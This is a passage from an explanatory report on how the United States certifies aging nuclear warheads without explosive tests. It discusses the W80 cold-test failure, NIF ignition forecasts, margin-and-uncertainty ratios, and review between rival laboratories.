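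The primary gave only a small fraction of its expected yield, too little to set off the second stage. Miller and colleagues called the result a complete surprise. After a long analysis, the designers modified the warhead and tested it again at low temperature, and it worked. The factory changed its specifications, and the W80 entered the stockpile. In 1987 the designers still could not reproduce the failure by calculating it from basic physics alone, without adjusting the code to the known result.

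Nobody had observed a nuclear explosion in a cold W80 before the design failed under those conditions. The designers' hydrodynamic tests included cold conditions but ended before the nuclear explosion. The earlier nuclear tests apparently did not include the cold extreme, and the computer models relied on what the designers had learned from both kinds of test.

Critics argued at the time that the laboratory should have done the cold test earlier. They may have been right, but under a ban the laboratory could not have done it at all, and every check it was allowed to make would have supported deploying a warhead that failed in the cold. However, the W80 is weak evidence against the warheads the United States kept after 1992, because the failed design never entered service and its replacement had passed a nuclear test at the same temperature.

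### Steps that magnify small changes

A warhead explodes in a rapid chain of steps, some of which magnify differences in the step before. In boosting, for example, fission heats the fusion fuel, the burning fuel releases neutrons, and the neutrons cause more fission. If the fuel does not get hot enough, most of the yield never appears.

A made-up example shows what this does to predictions. Suppose an early step has strength x, and the system's output, as a percentage of its full output, is

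output = 100 ÷ (1 + x^(−50))

| Strength of the early step | Output |
|---|---|
| 1.20 | 100% |
| 1.11 | 99.5% |
| 1.05 | 92% |
| 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.97 | 18% |

Weakening the early step by about 8 percent hardly changes the output when the step falls from 1.20 to 1.11, but removes four-fifths of it when the step falls from 1.05 to 0.97. Suppose a partial test puts the early step at 1.05, with an error of up to 10 percent either way. The output could then be anything from about 6 percent to nearly 100 percent, even though the test is fairly accurate. A checker therefore needs to know both how accurate the partial test is and how close the system is to the steep part of the curve.

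Steep steps also limit what a laboratory can learn from a small nuclear explosion. Miller and colleagues wrote that they could not reliably extrapolate from a test below one kiloton to the full performance of a primary. They compared the low limits under discussion in 1987 to a rule that would let rocket developers partially test the first stage and test the second once a year, but never test all the stages together. They did think it was worth studying how to certify warheads at reduced yields. The low-yield tests that American officials said in February 2026 they were ready to carry out would therefore be poor evidence of how a warhead performs at full yield, though they might help with other questions.

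### The laser that took ten years longer

Outsiders can compare predictions from related codes with full tests at the National Ignition Facility, because scientists can publish much of the work. The facility's laser heats a small metal cylinder, which gives off x-rays that crush a capsule of fusion fuel. Ignition means the fusion releases more energy than the laser delivered.

Forecasters once expected ignition at a laser energy of about 1 megajoule, according to *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022). By 2012 the laser was delivering 1.85 megajoules and the capsules still did not ignite. The 2022 paper put the estimates current at that time at roughly 5 to 10 megajoules, depending on the model. Later that year a capsule ignited at 2.05. The early forecast was too low by a factor of two, and the later ones were too high by a factor of 2.4 to 4.9, so learning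 from failure had made the forecasts worse. (The comparison is rough, since the energy needed depends on the capsule, and the designers had changed its material, size and thickness in the meantime.)

*Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an analysis by Clark and colleagues of a shot from March 2012. Clark and colleagues simulated the shot with one imperfection at a time, and then with all of them together. They measured the yield by the number of neutrons released.

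| Case | Neutrons | Reduction from a perfect implosion |
|---|---|---|
| No imperfections | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| Uneven x-rays only | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 8-fold |
| Support membrane only | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 15-fold |
| Surface roughness only | – | 5-fold |
| All together, in two dimensions | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 30-fold |
| All together, in three dimensions | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ | 50-fold |
| Measured | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | nearly 80-fold |

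The combined two-dimensional simulation gave a 30-fold reduction, whereas multiplying the three separate effects would have given a 600-fold reduction, even if each had been known exactly. The effects overlapped, and studying them one at a time could not have shown by how much. Their order of importance also changed between designs. In a September 2013 shot with a different laser pulse, the uneven x-rays did the most damage and the membrane did much less. The most detailed simulation of the 2012 shot gave 43 percent too many neutrons, although it was run after the result was known.

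### The forecast for December 2022

In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules, just short of ignition. When the laboratory repeated it with the same design, the results proved extremely sensitive to small variations in the capsule and in the way the laser energy arrived. The Livermore team used these variations to predict how a new design would behave:

1. The team ran about 30,000 simulations of the old design, varying eight inputs that stood for imperfections such as asymmetry and mixing.
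2. It trained a neural network to imitate the simulations, because the next step required about a million calculations.
3. For each real shot, it worked out which imperfections would explain the measurements.
4. It combined the answers into a statistical description of what tended to go wrong.
5. It adapted the network to the new design with a few dozen more simulations, applied the same imperfections, and calculated how often the design would ignite.

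This method assumes that the new design will suffer from the same imperfections as the old one. It also relied on few shots. The slides by Kustowski and colleagues list four, the record shot and three repeats. With only four measurements of a single quantity, the true scatter could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.7 times the observed scatter. The simulations helped to narrow this range, but only to the extent that they were accurate.

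The team finished in late November 2022 and showed its results to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. It gave the new design a 50.2 percent chance of ignition, compared with 17.3 percent for the 2021 design, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*. On 5 December the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fusion released 3.15. The shot used about 8 percent more laser energy and a thicker capsule than the 2021 record shot but released 2.3 times as much fusion energy, and such steep increases are hard to predict.

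Later accounts give different probabilities:

| Account | 2021 design | December 2022 shot |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis shown to leaders before the shot | 17.3% | 50.2% |
| Livermore slides, November 2023 | 7% | 48% |
| Paper in *Science*, 2025 | – | 74% |

The last figure comes from Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, which presents it as the model's predicted probability for the 2022 experiment. But Kelli Humbird, who co-wrote the paper, told Gizmodo that later changes to the model's physics had raised the prediction from 50 to 70 percent. Only the 50.2 percent was a blind prediction. The team calculated the higher figure with a model revised after the shot, so a checker should treat it as a hindcast.

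The prediction was truly blind, but one success does little to confirm it, because a 50 percent forecast fits a failure equally well. The forecast of the energy released was a harder test. Brian Spears, who helped to lead the modelling, recalled that the result fell towards the upper end of the range to which the model assigned a 50 percent probability. If forecasts are well calibrated, results fall within such a range half the time.

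Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also reports a projected yield of two to three times the 2021 record, or 2.7 to 4.1 megajoules, and the measured 3.15 megajoules is well inside that range. However, if the chance of exceeding 2.05 megajoules was 50.2 percent, the median forecast was almost exactly 2.05 megajoules, and the logarithmic error was +0.43. Agreeing beforehand with an outside checker on which number to score would have made clear which one was the prediction.

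Humbird said that one good prediction does not validate a model, and the team then predicted later shots. Kustowski and colleagues report that these shots confirmed the predictions, although they write more cautiously in the abstract of their talk that the shots "begin to form a validation set". A checker would need nearly 30 shots of one design to tell a true ignition rate of 50 percent from one of 74 percent, which would take more than a year at the rate Humbird describes, a couple of dozen attempts a year.

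The early capsules' failures don't mean that warheads would fail too, because the capsules operated close to the threshold of ignition and the warhead codes can draw on more than 1,000 nuclear tests. The facility's history is more useful as a warning about predictions outside tested conditions. The National Academies committee suggested that the laboratories might not have done enough preliminary experiments to check their physics before trying for ignition. The forecast improved because the laboratory could keep firing full-scale shots, about ten a year with real fusion fuel, and learn from what went wrong. A test ban prevents anyone from collecting the same kind of data on old warheads.

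### Better understanding or an eroding basis

Zimmerman and Dorn (2002), early supporters of the approach, granted in *Computer Simulation and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* that the old codes contained poorly understood numbers that designers often had to adjust to match the tests. But they believed that better codes, together with experiments and the test archive, should allow the United States to maintain its stockpile indefinitely. They also thought the laboratories could introduce new weapons without testing if the designs used concepts similar to proven ones.

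Much of the programme has gone as its planners hoped. In 1993 they wanted computers 10,000 times faster than the best then available within ten years, before the last designers with test experience retired. Reis and colleagues wrote that by 2016 the laboratories had passed that goal by a factor of 200. The finding that plutonium ages slowly is probably the best example of better understanding, since it replaced a fear with measurements. Even when testing was legal, the laboratories had solved most stockpile problems without a nuclear test. For instance, when parts of the W58 missile warhead corroded, designers corrected the fault using calculations and test experience with a similar problem in another weapon.

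In *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019), John Hopkins and David Sharp accept that the science has improved but deny that it can replace tests. Nearly all the old tests used newly made devices, but the warheads have since aged, and the laboratories have refurbished some of them. These changes may be small but could still have large effects, particularly in designs that engineers optimised to fit tight limits on size and weight. Hopkins and Sharp do not claim that a reliable simulation is impossible, but they argue that only a record of correct predictions for warheads in their present state could show that a laboratory had one.

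Hopkins and Sharp also think the standard of proof has slipped. The laboratories used to have direct evidence that a weapon worked, but now they rely on having found no evidence that it doesn't. Supporters reply that decades of inspection have found no problem that required a nuclear test. Hopkins and Sharp answer that some serious problems in the past were revealed by nuclear tests. In 1987 Livermore said this had happened with three-quarters of the designs that needed a test after deployment. If that proportion still held, inspectors would find one such fault in four. That estimate is probably too pessimistic today, because inspections and experiments have improved so much, but nobody can measure by how much.

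Hopkins and Sharp are right about the missing record, but a few new explosions would not supply it. One successful test of an old warhead would, on its own, be consistent with a miss rate as high as 95 percent. Even during the Cold War, the laboratories had to use judgement to extend a handful of results to untested conditions. The main benefit of a new test would be the chance of exposing a gross failure like the W80's, and its value depends on how likely such a failure is in a warhead that has changed only slightly. Hopkins and Sharp explain why such a failure is possible but do not estimate its probability.

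Their worry about judgement has more support. The National Academies committee found that the weapons codes at Livermore and Los Alamos lacked systematic documentation of their physics and design, and that the laboratories relied on the developers' memories instead. Livermore recognised this as a serious defect. The team for each of its main codes had shrunk from about 25 full-time staff to about 17, while the work had grown. If those people leave, their successors may be unable to explain why a code gives the answer it does, and they will not be able to use nuclear tests to find their mistakes.

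### Experiments and official assessments, 2024–2026

The United States carried out its 34th subcritical experiment on 14 May 2024 (Kimball, 2024, *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment*). It took place in an underground laboratory in Nevada and was the first in a series called Nimble, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2024), which runs the American weapons programme. Test-site officials had scheduled the next experiment for April 2025. In November 2025, Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) still listed the May 2024 experiment as the last one publicly known. The agency's former acting head had not answered the publication's question about whether the April experiment happened.

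The government is enlarging the underground laboratory in Nevada, which should allow more frequent experiments. However, Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* reports that a federal safety board wants to know whether the geological faults running through it are active. Livermore also tested plutonium at the National Ignition Facility in late 2025 to study how well a weapon would withstand an enemy's missile defences, according to Exchange Monitor's *Lawrence Livermore's National Ignition Facility completes plutonium experiment* (2025). NNSA set off an underground explosion in Nevada on 30 September 2026, but it used only chemical explosives and was meant to improve detection of other countries' nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

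On 13 May 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a Senate committee that the heads of the weapons laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces had again certified the stockpile as reliable on the basis of non-explosive testing. He said the president might have other reasons to order a nuclear test (TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*). Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, told the same hearing that his agency runs more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year. That many tests can reveal a lot about ageing parts and poor workmanship, but the number alone should not reassure a checker, because the W80 had also passed its non-nuclear tests.

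## Comparing performance margins with uncertainty

A laboratory can certify a warhead by showing that it will get past every point at which it could fail, with room to spare, even if the laboratory can't predict the exact yield. Suppose a primary must release 5 kilotons to set off the second stage, and the designers can show that it will release at least 7. Whether the true figure is 8 or 9 hardly matters for certification.

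Around 2001, Livermore and Los Alamos began to build a common method on this idea. They named the method quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Goodwin and Juzaitis, senior weapons managers at the laboratories, described it in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2006), which they first wrote in 2003. They presented QMU as an adaptation of standard engineering practice.

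The method suits the steps in a warhead's explosion that have a sharp threshold, like ignition in a petrol engine. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) made this comparison in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, a review for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government. An engineer can be confident that the fuel will ignite without knowing the spark's exact energy, provided it is well above the minimum.

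### From a list of failures to a ratio

The laboratory goes through these steps:

1. Experts list the ways the warhead could fail. Los Alamos follows the explosion in time and marks its critical stages, which it calls performance gates. Livermore starts from credible faults, such as cracked explosive or corroded metal.
2. For each item, they choose a quantity to calculate or measure, such as the primary's yield, and set the threshold below which the warhead fails.
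3. They estimate the expected value of that quantity under the worst conditions the warhead has to tolerate. Raboin (2013), in *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship*, a guide for newcomers at Livermore, sums up the usual worst case as "old and cold".
4. They subtract the threshold from the expected value to get the margin, M.
5. They estimate how far both the threshold and the expected value could be wrong, and combine these errors into a total uncertainty, U.
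6. They divide M by U. The result must exceed 1 by a comfortable amount for every item on the list.

The *Overview* of the National Research Council's 2009 evaluation, which Congress requested, applies the steps to a detonator. The detonator needs 100 volts to fire, give or take 5, and the firing system supplies 150, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts, the total uncertainty is 15, and M/U is 3.3. Engineers can check those numbers by firing many detonators, but for a primary's yield they have to get most of the numbers from computer codes, old tests and expert judgement.

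### Leaving out one source of uncertainty

Suppose a primary must deliver 100 units of energy to set off the second stage, and its designers expect it to deliver 140 in the worst conditions. The margin (M) is 40. The designers know of three sources of uncertainty: the threshold could be off by 5 units, the computer code's prediction by 10, and any one primary could differ from the design by 5. The total uncertainty (U) is 20, so M/U is 2. If the laboratory requires a ratio of at least 1.5, the warhead passes.

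Then a reviewer notices that the uncertainty estimate leaves out a replacement material whose behaviour in the cold could change the output by up to 30 units. U rises to 50 and M/U falls to 0.8. The warhead now fails the assessment, although neither the warhead nor its expected output has changed.

Simple addition assumes that every error could go the wrong way at once. Raboin's guide instead adds their squares and takes the square root, as is usual for independent errors. This gives a smaller total:

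| Sources included | U by addition | M/U | U by squares | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 20 | 2.0 | 12.2 | 3.3 |
| Those three and one of 10 units | 30 | 1.3 | 15.8 | 2.5 |
| Those three and one of 30 units | 50 | 0.8 | 32.4 | 1.2 |

If the missing source of uncertainty contributes 30 units, the warhead fails by both methods. If it contributes 10, the warhead fails when the uncertainties are added directly but passes easily when they are combined as the square root of the sum of their squares. A laboratory that chooses the method after seeing the numbers can therefore sometimes choose whether the warhead passes.

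### How large the ratio has to be

Goodwin and Juzaitis wrote that the margin must "significantly exceed" the uncertainty. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), pointed out in *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) that they did not define "significantly". Livermore's later guide treats margin-to-uncertainty ratios above 3 as high confidence and ratios below 2 as lower confidence.

How much assurance a ratio of 3 gives depends on what U stands for. If U is a firm limit on the error, any ratio above 1 is enough. If U is one standard deviation of a bell curve, a ratio of 1 leaves a 16 percent chance of failure, and a ratio of 3 leaves about one chance in 740. But Eardley and colleagues warned that the curve may have long tails, which would make large errors much more common. On a Lorentzian curve, a standard long-tailed example, with U as the half-width of the peak, a ratio of 3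 leaves about one chance in ten of failure. Reducing that to one in 740 would require a ratio of more than 200. There are too few data on the nuclear parts of a warhead to establish which curve is right.

In their 2007 assessments, Livermore defined U as one standard deviation and Los Alamos as two, according to the National Research Council's *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*. A ratio of 3 at Livermore would have been 1.5 at Los Alamos. They also set the primary's threshold differently. Los Alamos used the primary yield that would produce more than 80 percent of the warhead's total yield, and Livermore used 90 percent. JASON's reviewers subtracted U from the margin before dividing by U, so a 2 on their scale is a 3 on the laboratories'.

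A good ratio for every item does not give the probability that the whole warhead will work. If a warhead had to pass twenty independent gates, each with one chance in 740 of failure, it would fail about 2.7 percent of the time. Real gates are not independent, because a primary that barely passes one may enter the next in a weaker state. Officials from Livermore and Los Alamos told GAO that they do not try to calculate an overall probability.

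The armed forces nevertheless receive a reliability figure for each complete weapon every year. Raboin explains that there are too few test data to measure the reliability of the nuclear part, so the laboratories assert that it is 1.0. The official figure therefore gives an outside checker no evidence that the nuclear part works.

### Random variation and lack of knowledge

Some of the uncertainty in U is aleatory, meaning random variation between warheads caused by factory tolerances or different batches of material. The rest is epistemic, meaning it comes from lack of knowledge. For example, the designers may have the wrong value for the strength of a metal under extreme pressure, and that error would apply to every warhead of that design.

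The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology* shows with a contrived example why the difference matters. In one stockpile, random variation makes 10 percent of the warheads fail. In another, the warheads are practically identical, and there is a 10 percent chance that none works because the designers have misjudged a material. Any single warhead has a 90 percent chance of working in either stockpile. If the errors follow bell curves and U is one standard deviation, M/U is also 1.28 for both.

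If each warhead has a 90 percent chance of working and failures are random, a commander who aims two at one target has a 99 percent chance that at least one works. The chance stays at 90 percent if the risk of failure comes from the possibility that the designers misjudged the material, because both warheads would then fail together. Out of 1,000 warheads, random variation would leave about 100 duds, which a planner can allow for, while a misjudged material would leave 1,000. A factory can reduce random variation by tightening its tolerances, but a gap in knowledge calls for experiments.

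Combining the two kinds of uncertainty into one number can hide the worst case. Suppose the margin is 40 units, and random variation and the designers' uncertainty about a material each have a standard deviation of 10. The square root of the sum of their squares gives a U of 14.1, which implies that about one warhead in 430 will fail. But there is roughly a 2 percent chance that the material is at least 20 units worse than the designers think. In that case, at least half the margin would be gone and at least one warhead in 44 would fail, about ten times the rate implied by the combined figure.

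Pilch, Trucano and Helton objected in *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (2006) that a decision-maker who sees only the ratio cannot tell how the laboratory arrived at U. They worked mainly at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for a warhead's non-nuclear parts. They also noted that random variation counts as lack of knowledge when nobody has enough data to describe it. Most designs had fewer than ten nuclear tests, so much of what looks like ordinary manufacturing scatter in a warhead's yield counts as lack of knowledge.

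The National Research Council recommended that the laboratories look into reporting the two kinds of uncertainty separately, as analysts of nuclear reactor accidents already did. A laboratory might then say that it is 90 percent confident that at least 95 percent of its warheads will work. The president could tell from this statement, but not from a single ratio, whether the danger was a few failed warheads or the loss of a whole warhead type.

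### What the reviewers found

JASON examined the method in 2004 at the request of NNSA, the agency that runs the weapons programme. Eardley and colleagues judged it "highly promising" but unfinished, and found that headquarters staff, managers and scientists disagreed about what it was. Most of the failure modes they heard about had ratios between 2 and 10. Designers changed one component because its ratio was unsatisfactory, and lost a small amount of margin elsewhere. Los Alamos later made two design changes to the primary of the W88, a submarine missile warhead, after a similar analysis. These cases are fairly good evidence that the method helps a laboratory decide what to fix, but they don't show that its ratios are right, because nobody could test the warheads.

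GAO reported that Livermore calculated a single ratio for a key failure mode of the W80 but admitted that it had limited scientific support for how it combined the uncertainties. Los Alamos preferred not to give a single ratio for the W76, another submarine missile warhead, partly because it feared that the Defense Department would think the method more formal than it was. Sandia said that the other two laboratories had left it out of the method's development. NNSA had told Congress that the work was 10 percent complete at the end of fiscal year 2004, but its officials could not show how they had measured this, and one said such percentages were not very meaningful.

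NNSA replied that the laboratories already used the method effectively and that two independent approaches gave more confidence than one. Agreement between two teams is indeed more convincing when they use different approaches than when they share a formula. But independent approaches add confidence only if someone compares the answers, and the National Research Council found no organised attempt to compare the laboratories' ways of estimating uncertainty.

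The National Research Council called the method sound and valuable but found large gaps in its use. Its *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* reported that in the 2007 assessments, the laboratories had explicitly applied the method to only one measure for each warhead, whether the primary would yield enough to drive the second stage. This is probably the most important question about an old warhead, but the laboratories had not yet reported margins and uncertainties for the other critical gates.

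The estimates of U had gaps too. The laboratories still relied mostly on varying the inputs to their codes, and in practice they did not estimate the error from dividing an explosion into a limited number of cells. The National Research Council said that four adjustable numbers in the codes, called "knobs", together represented the largest gap in scientific understanding of the explosion. JASON had earlier urged the laboratories to reduce the uncertainty in one of the main knobs to below about 5 percent.

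### Certifying a new design without a test

Congress wanted the 2009 evaluation partly because of a proposed new weapon, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. NNSA feared that repeated repairs would take the old warheads further from the designs it had tested. Livermore proposed a warhead that was heavier for its yield, which left room for a larger margin. The council had to judge whether a laboratory could certify such a design without a nuclear test.

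The National Research Council's *QMU and the RRW Program* concluded that a laboratory could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if the design was "close" enough to designs that had passed tests. The laboratory would have to base the design on well-understood physics, fill any gaps with non-nuclear experiments, and have a more mature version of QMU than existed at the time. The council suggested margin-to-uncertainty ratios above about 3. It also preferred a design that lay between two tested ones to a design that went beyond them.

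The laboratories had no agreed way to measure closeness, and the council did not offer one. The size of a change is not an adequate measure, because a small change towards a failure threshold can be worse than a large change away from it. A change may also move a design away from one threshold and towards another. For example, adding plutonium to a primary can raise its yield, but it may also make a nuclear explosion more likely if the surrounding explosive goes off by accident at a single point. If a laboratory reported only the yield margin, the new design would look better even though its safety margin had shrunk.

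The council also criticised the experiments planned for Livermore's design because the schedule left too little time to resolve a failure. It suggested that the laboratory design an experiment that should produce abnormal behaviour and check whether it did. An outside checker could ask for the same kind of experiment. Predicting where a non-nuclear experiment will go wrong is a harder test of a code than predicting another success, and the result is direct evidence of whether the designers have put the threshold in the right place.

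Congress refused to fund the warhead for the 2008 budget year, before the evaluation came out, so the laboratories never had to make the full argument for it. The council's answer reasonably describes what such an argument would need. But without a measure of how closely the new warhead resembled the old ones, a checker would still depend heavily on the designers' opinion that it was similar.

### What a checker can do with the numbers

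QMU mainly helps an outside checker by providing explicit numbers to challenge. Before QMU, a designer might just say that a warhead had plenty of margin. Now a panel can ask which experiment established the threshold, whether U is one standard deviation or two, and what the ratio would be if one error were twice as large. It can also ask why a ratio has changed. Raboin reports that ratios for old warheads have mostly risen because the laboratories revised their estimates of U, not because anyone altered the warheads. The increase is good news if new measurements justify the smaller U, so the panel should ask to see them.

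The checker needs access and expertise to use the list fully. The National Research Council thought an outside body could review the laboratories' approach but could not analyze their results itself. The Council recommended that the laboratories review one another's work.

The method gives no protection against a failure that nobody listed. Seven of the designs in Livermore's 1987 list of problems had an unexpected sensitivity to radioactive ageing, and no one could have calculated a ratio for that sensitivity before someone thought of it. Goodwin and Juzaitis proposed separate "red teams" to look for such omissions. Raboin regards an unrecognised failure mode as the most serious kind of unknown. Eardley and colleagues acknowledged the danger but did not want it to paralyse the programme. They argued that the designers by then understood nearly everything about warheads, at least qualitatively,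 and that anyone could use the fear of unknown unknowns to block every alternative to testing. They were right that analysis cannot rule out every surprise, but they may have been slightly too confident in the designers' understanding, since Livermore had never fully explained the W84's low yield.

An understated U can be just as dangerous. The W80's designers had thought of the cold but were too sure of the result, so a better list would not have helped. The method can make this mistake harder to catch, because a U that is too small produces a high ratio, and Raboin's guide directs further analysis to ratios below 2. A checker should also examine some of the high ratios. Pilch and colleagues suggest widening the ranges beyond what the evidence justifies to see whether the warhead comes near an unexpected threshold.

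JASON's reviewers also proposed measuring how often nuclear tests had confounded the experts who planned them. They estimated from informal conversations that this had happened in about 24 of nearly 1,200 American tests, or 2 percent, and suggested that an independent historian make a proper count and publish the rate. They thought 2 percent probably overstated the danger for modern warheads, which had been tested and analyzed more than earlier ones. But the figure covers tests of every kind, including easy ones, and Livermore's surprises were concentrated in warheads that had aged or changed. The rate in tests of such warheads would be more useful to a checker assessing an old or rebuilt one, and it could well be higher.

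### When a large margin is enough

The laboratories answer many of these doubts by arguing that a large margin makes an exact prediction unnecessary. In the invented example, suppose the designers had made the primary stronger, so that they expected 200 units instead of 140. The margin would then be 100. The forgotten 30 units would still raise U from 20 to 50, but M/U would fall only to 2, so the warhead would pass even though the designers had underestimated the uncertainty.

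Comparing margins with uncertainty works when the danger is that a known quantity will fall short, the checker can put a believable limit on the shortfall, and the designers can add margin without creating a new problem. For example, they can replace a warhead's fusion gas more often. The gas contains tritium, which decays, so fresh gas restores margin and also brings the warhead closer to the condition in which the laboratories tested it. Redesigning the primary might add more margin, but it would make the warhead less like the ones they tested.

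The answer is weaker for many U.S. missile warheads, because their designers accepted smaller margins to save weight and size. Los Alamos told the council that the W88's primary had only a small margin even under the best conditions. Even a large margin may not cover a large, unexpected shortfall. If the stronger primary in the example gave half its expected output, as the B43 bomb once did, it would deliver 100 units, exactly the threshold.

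For old warheads, much depends on how the margin changes as the plutonium ages. JASON (2026) reviewed this research and reported that the laboratories are on track to update each weapon system's margins and uncertainties, as a function of plutonium age, by the 2030 budget year. The laboratories had to revise their research plan because new equipment for subcritical experiments is late. JASON expects the revised plan to reduce the uncertainty further if the government funds it properly.

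## Review by rival laboratories and outside panels

Many of the numbers in a warhead's margins and uncertainties come from the designers' judgement, and without nuclear tests the main check on that judgement is review by other experts. Their approval means that competent people looked for a mistake and did not find one, so its strength as evidence depends on how likely they were to find a mistake if there was one.

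The chance that reviewers will catch an error depends on their skill and on their independence from the developer, which is rarely complete. A physicist from a rival laboratory has no stake in the design but may have learned the subject from the same teachers and old tests as the designers. A university professor may have a fresh view but see only what the developer chooses to show. It also matters who picked the reviewers, who pays them, whether they can run their own calculations, and who reads their reports.

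### From occasional review to a yearly routine

While nuclear testing was legal, a test usually settled disputes over whether a design would work. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a study that Congress ordered, describes review between Los Alamos and Livermore in those years as infrequent, informal, and most likely after a failed test. Competition served some of the same purpose as review. The government founded Livermore in 1952 partly to reduce the risk that designers at Los Alamos would overlook problems, and the two laboratories went on to hold more than 50 formal design competitions. Los Alamos also showed that an x-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb, which Livermore was developing, would not work.

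After 1992 the laboratories had to rely more on review. In 1996 and 1997, a team from Livermore and another from Los Alamos separately reviewed the design, test history and inspection results of the W76, a submarine warhead designed at Los Alamos. This was probably the most thorough review of the period, but the laboratories did not repeat it. They switched to smaller reviews, which people found less cumbersome. In 2001 Livermore took over the refurbishment of the W80, another Los Alamos design, and had to build its own computer model of the warhead. Los Alamos then reviewed Livermore's work.

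Since 2008 the two laboratories have routinely assessed each other's warheads. In 2015, according to the National Academies, the director of the laboratory responsible for a warhead listed questions about its safety, reliability and effectiveness. A team at the other laboratory answered them using its own codes and models, and reported directly to that director. The director also read the design team's response, then wrote a yearly letter assessing the warhead. These letters go to the secretaries of energy and defense, who send them to the president.

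Two other groups contribute to the yearly assessment. Under a 2003 law, a "red team" with members from all three weapons laboratories challenges the design team's assumptions. The commander of the nuclear forces, advised by a panel of retired weapons designers and officers, writes a separate letter.

This arrangement gives the reviewers their own tools and direct access to someone with authority. But the director of the laboratory under review chooses the questions, so they may not cover a fault the director hasn't thought of. The results also go only to the director, which the National Academies count as an advantage because people speak more freely when no money depends on the outcome. In the competition to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, by contrast, each team criticised the other's design in a large meeting, in front of the officials who would choose between them. This improved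 both designs but caused mistrust that still remained in 2015.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose a warhead assessment contains 100 errors, and each of two reviewers misses 20 percent of them. If their misses are independent, both reviewers will miss about four of the errors (0.2 × 0.2 × 100).

Now suppose that ten of the errors come from an assumption that both reviewers learned as students and never question. Both miss all ten. To have the same overall miss rate as before, each also misses ten of the other 90, independently. The share of errors that both miss is then

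0.10 + 0.90 × (0.10 ÷ 0.90)² = 0.111

| Out of 100 errors | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer finds | 80 | 80 |
| Both find | 64 | 71 |
| Only one finds | 32 | 18 |
| Neither finds | 4 | 11 |

Each reviewer is as good as before, but nearly three times as many errors are missed. A third reviewer of the same kind would cut the number missed from four to about one in the first case, but only from 11 to ten in the second.

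The reviewers also agree more when they share a blind spot, which makes the problem hard to see from their reports. The second reviewer finds 80 percent of the errors that the first one found if the two are independent, and 89 percent if they share a blind spot. A checker who didn't know the true number of errors might estimate it by dividing the 80 errors each reviewer found by this overlap. For independent reviewers, 80 ÷ 0.80 correctly gives 100 errors, of which they have found 96. With the shared blind spot, 80 ÷ 0.89 gives 90. The reviewers have found 89, so the checker would conclude that one error was left when there were really 11.

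A checker could instead plant errors in a calculation and count how many the reviewers catch. This measures their miss rate directly, but only for the kinds of error the checker thought to plant.

Los Alamos and Livermore have tried to keep their errors independent. In 2015 they used different codes and different descriptions of how plutonium responds to pressure. A programming mistake at one laboratory is unlikely to appear in the other's code, so agreement between their results is good evidence against such mistakes. It is much weaker evidence against an error in the old test data, which both laboratories use, or in an assumption that every American weapons designer shares. If two teams had calculated Castle Bravo's yield separately in 1954, and both had treated lithium-7 as inert, they could have agreed closely and both been badly wrong.

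Disagreement between laboratories is easier to interpret than agreement, because at least one team must be wrong. Paul Peercy, who co-chaired the 2015 study, told a congressional subcommittee that the two laboratories' models do give different answers. "So the question is, which one is right?" he said (House Armed Services Committee, *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition*, 2016).

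The laboratories had long disagreed about plutonium, for example. They resolved some of their differences by examining where each one's approach did and did not fit the measurements. This was sensible and reduced the uncertainty in their simulations, but it also made the laboratories somewhat less independent, because reconciled models tend to agree afterwards whether or not they are right. A checker should therefore ask whether each team committed to its answer before seeing the other's.

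### What the National Academies found in 2015

The National Academies judged review at the laboratories to be generally "healthy and robust." Each laboratory took part in about 800 reviews a year. At Los Alamos and Livermore, about half were entirely internal, and roughly a quarter included someone from outside the weapons complex.

Some of the best contributions came from reviewers with no experience of weapons work. At Sandia, which makes the non-nuclear parts, several in-house reviews missed a mathematical error in a safety signal. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had never worked on weapons systems found it. A nuclear fuel specialist with no weapons experience suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it. The National Academies concluded that a group made up only of insiders may be too close to the work to notice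 subtle weaknesses. Sandia's written rules called for outside experts, but it used them only occasionally. Los Alamos and Livermore had no written rules for most reviews, and Peercy called their process "a bit ad hoc".

Reviewers may also find a fault without getting it fixed. In one case, they raised a concern about a deteriorating part, but their evidence was not solid enough to persuade the production team to spend money on it. In other cases, the Air Force or Navy declined to act, perhaps because of cost.

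The study also looked for cases where review had failed to find a problem and found no clear ones. This is weaker evidence for review than it seems, because a flaw that review misses in the nuclear part of a warhead usually stays hidden when nobody can test the warhead. The laboratories themselves also supplied many of the examples of successful review.

They argued more convincingly that nuclear tests would have found few, if any, of the problems that reviewers caught. A test gives a yield, but explaining that yield may take years of analysis. Reviewers, however, would have missed some of the worst surprises that tests revealed. For example, a reviewer with the same experiments and calculations as the W80's designers would probably have shared their confidence before the cold test.

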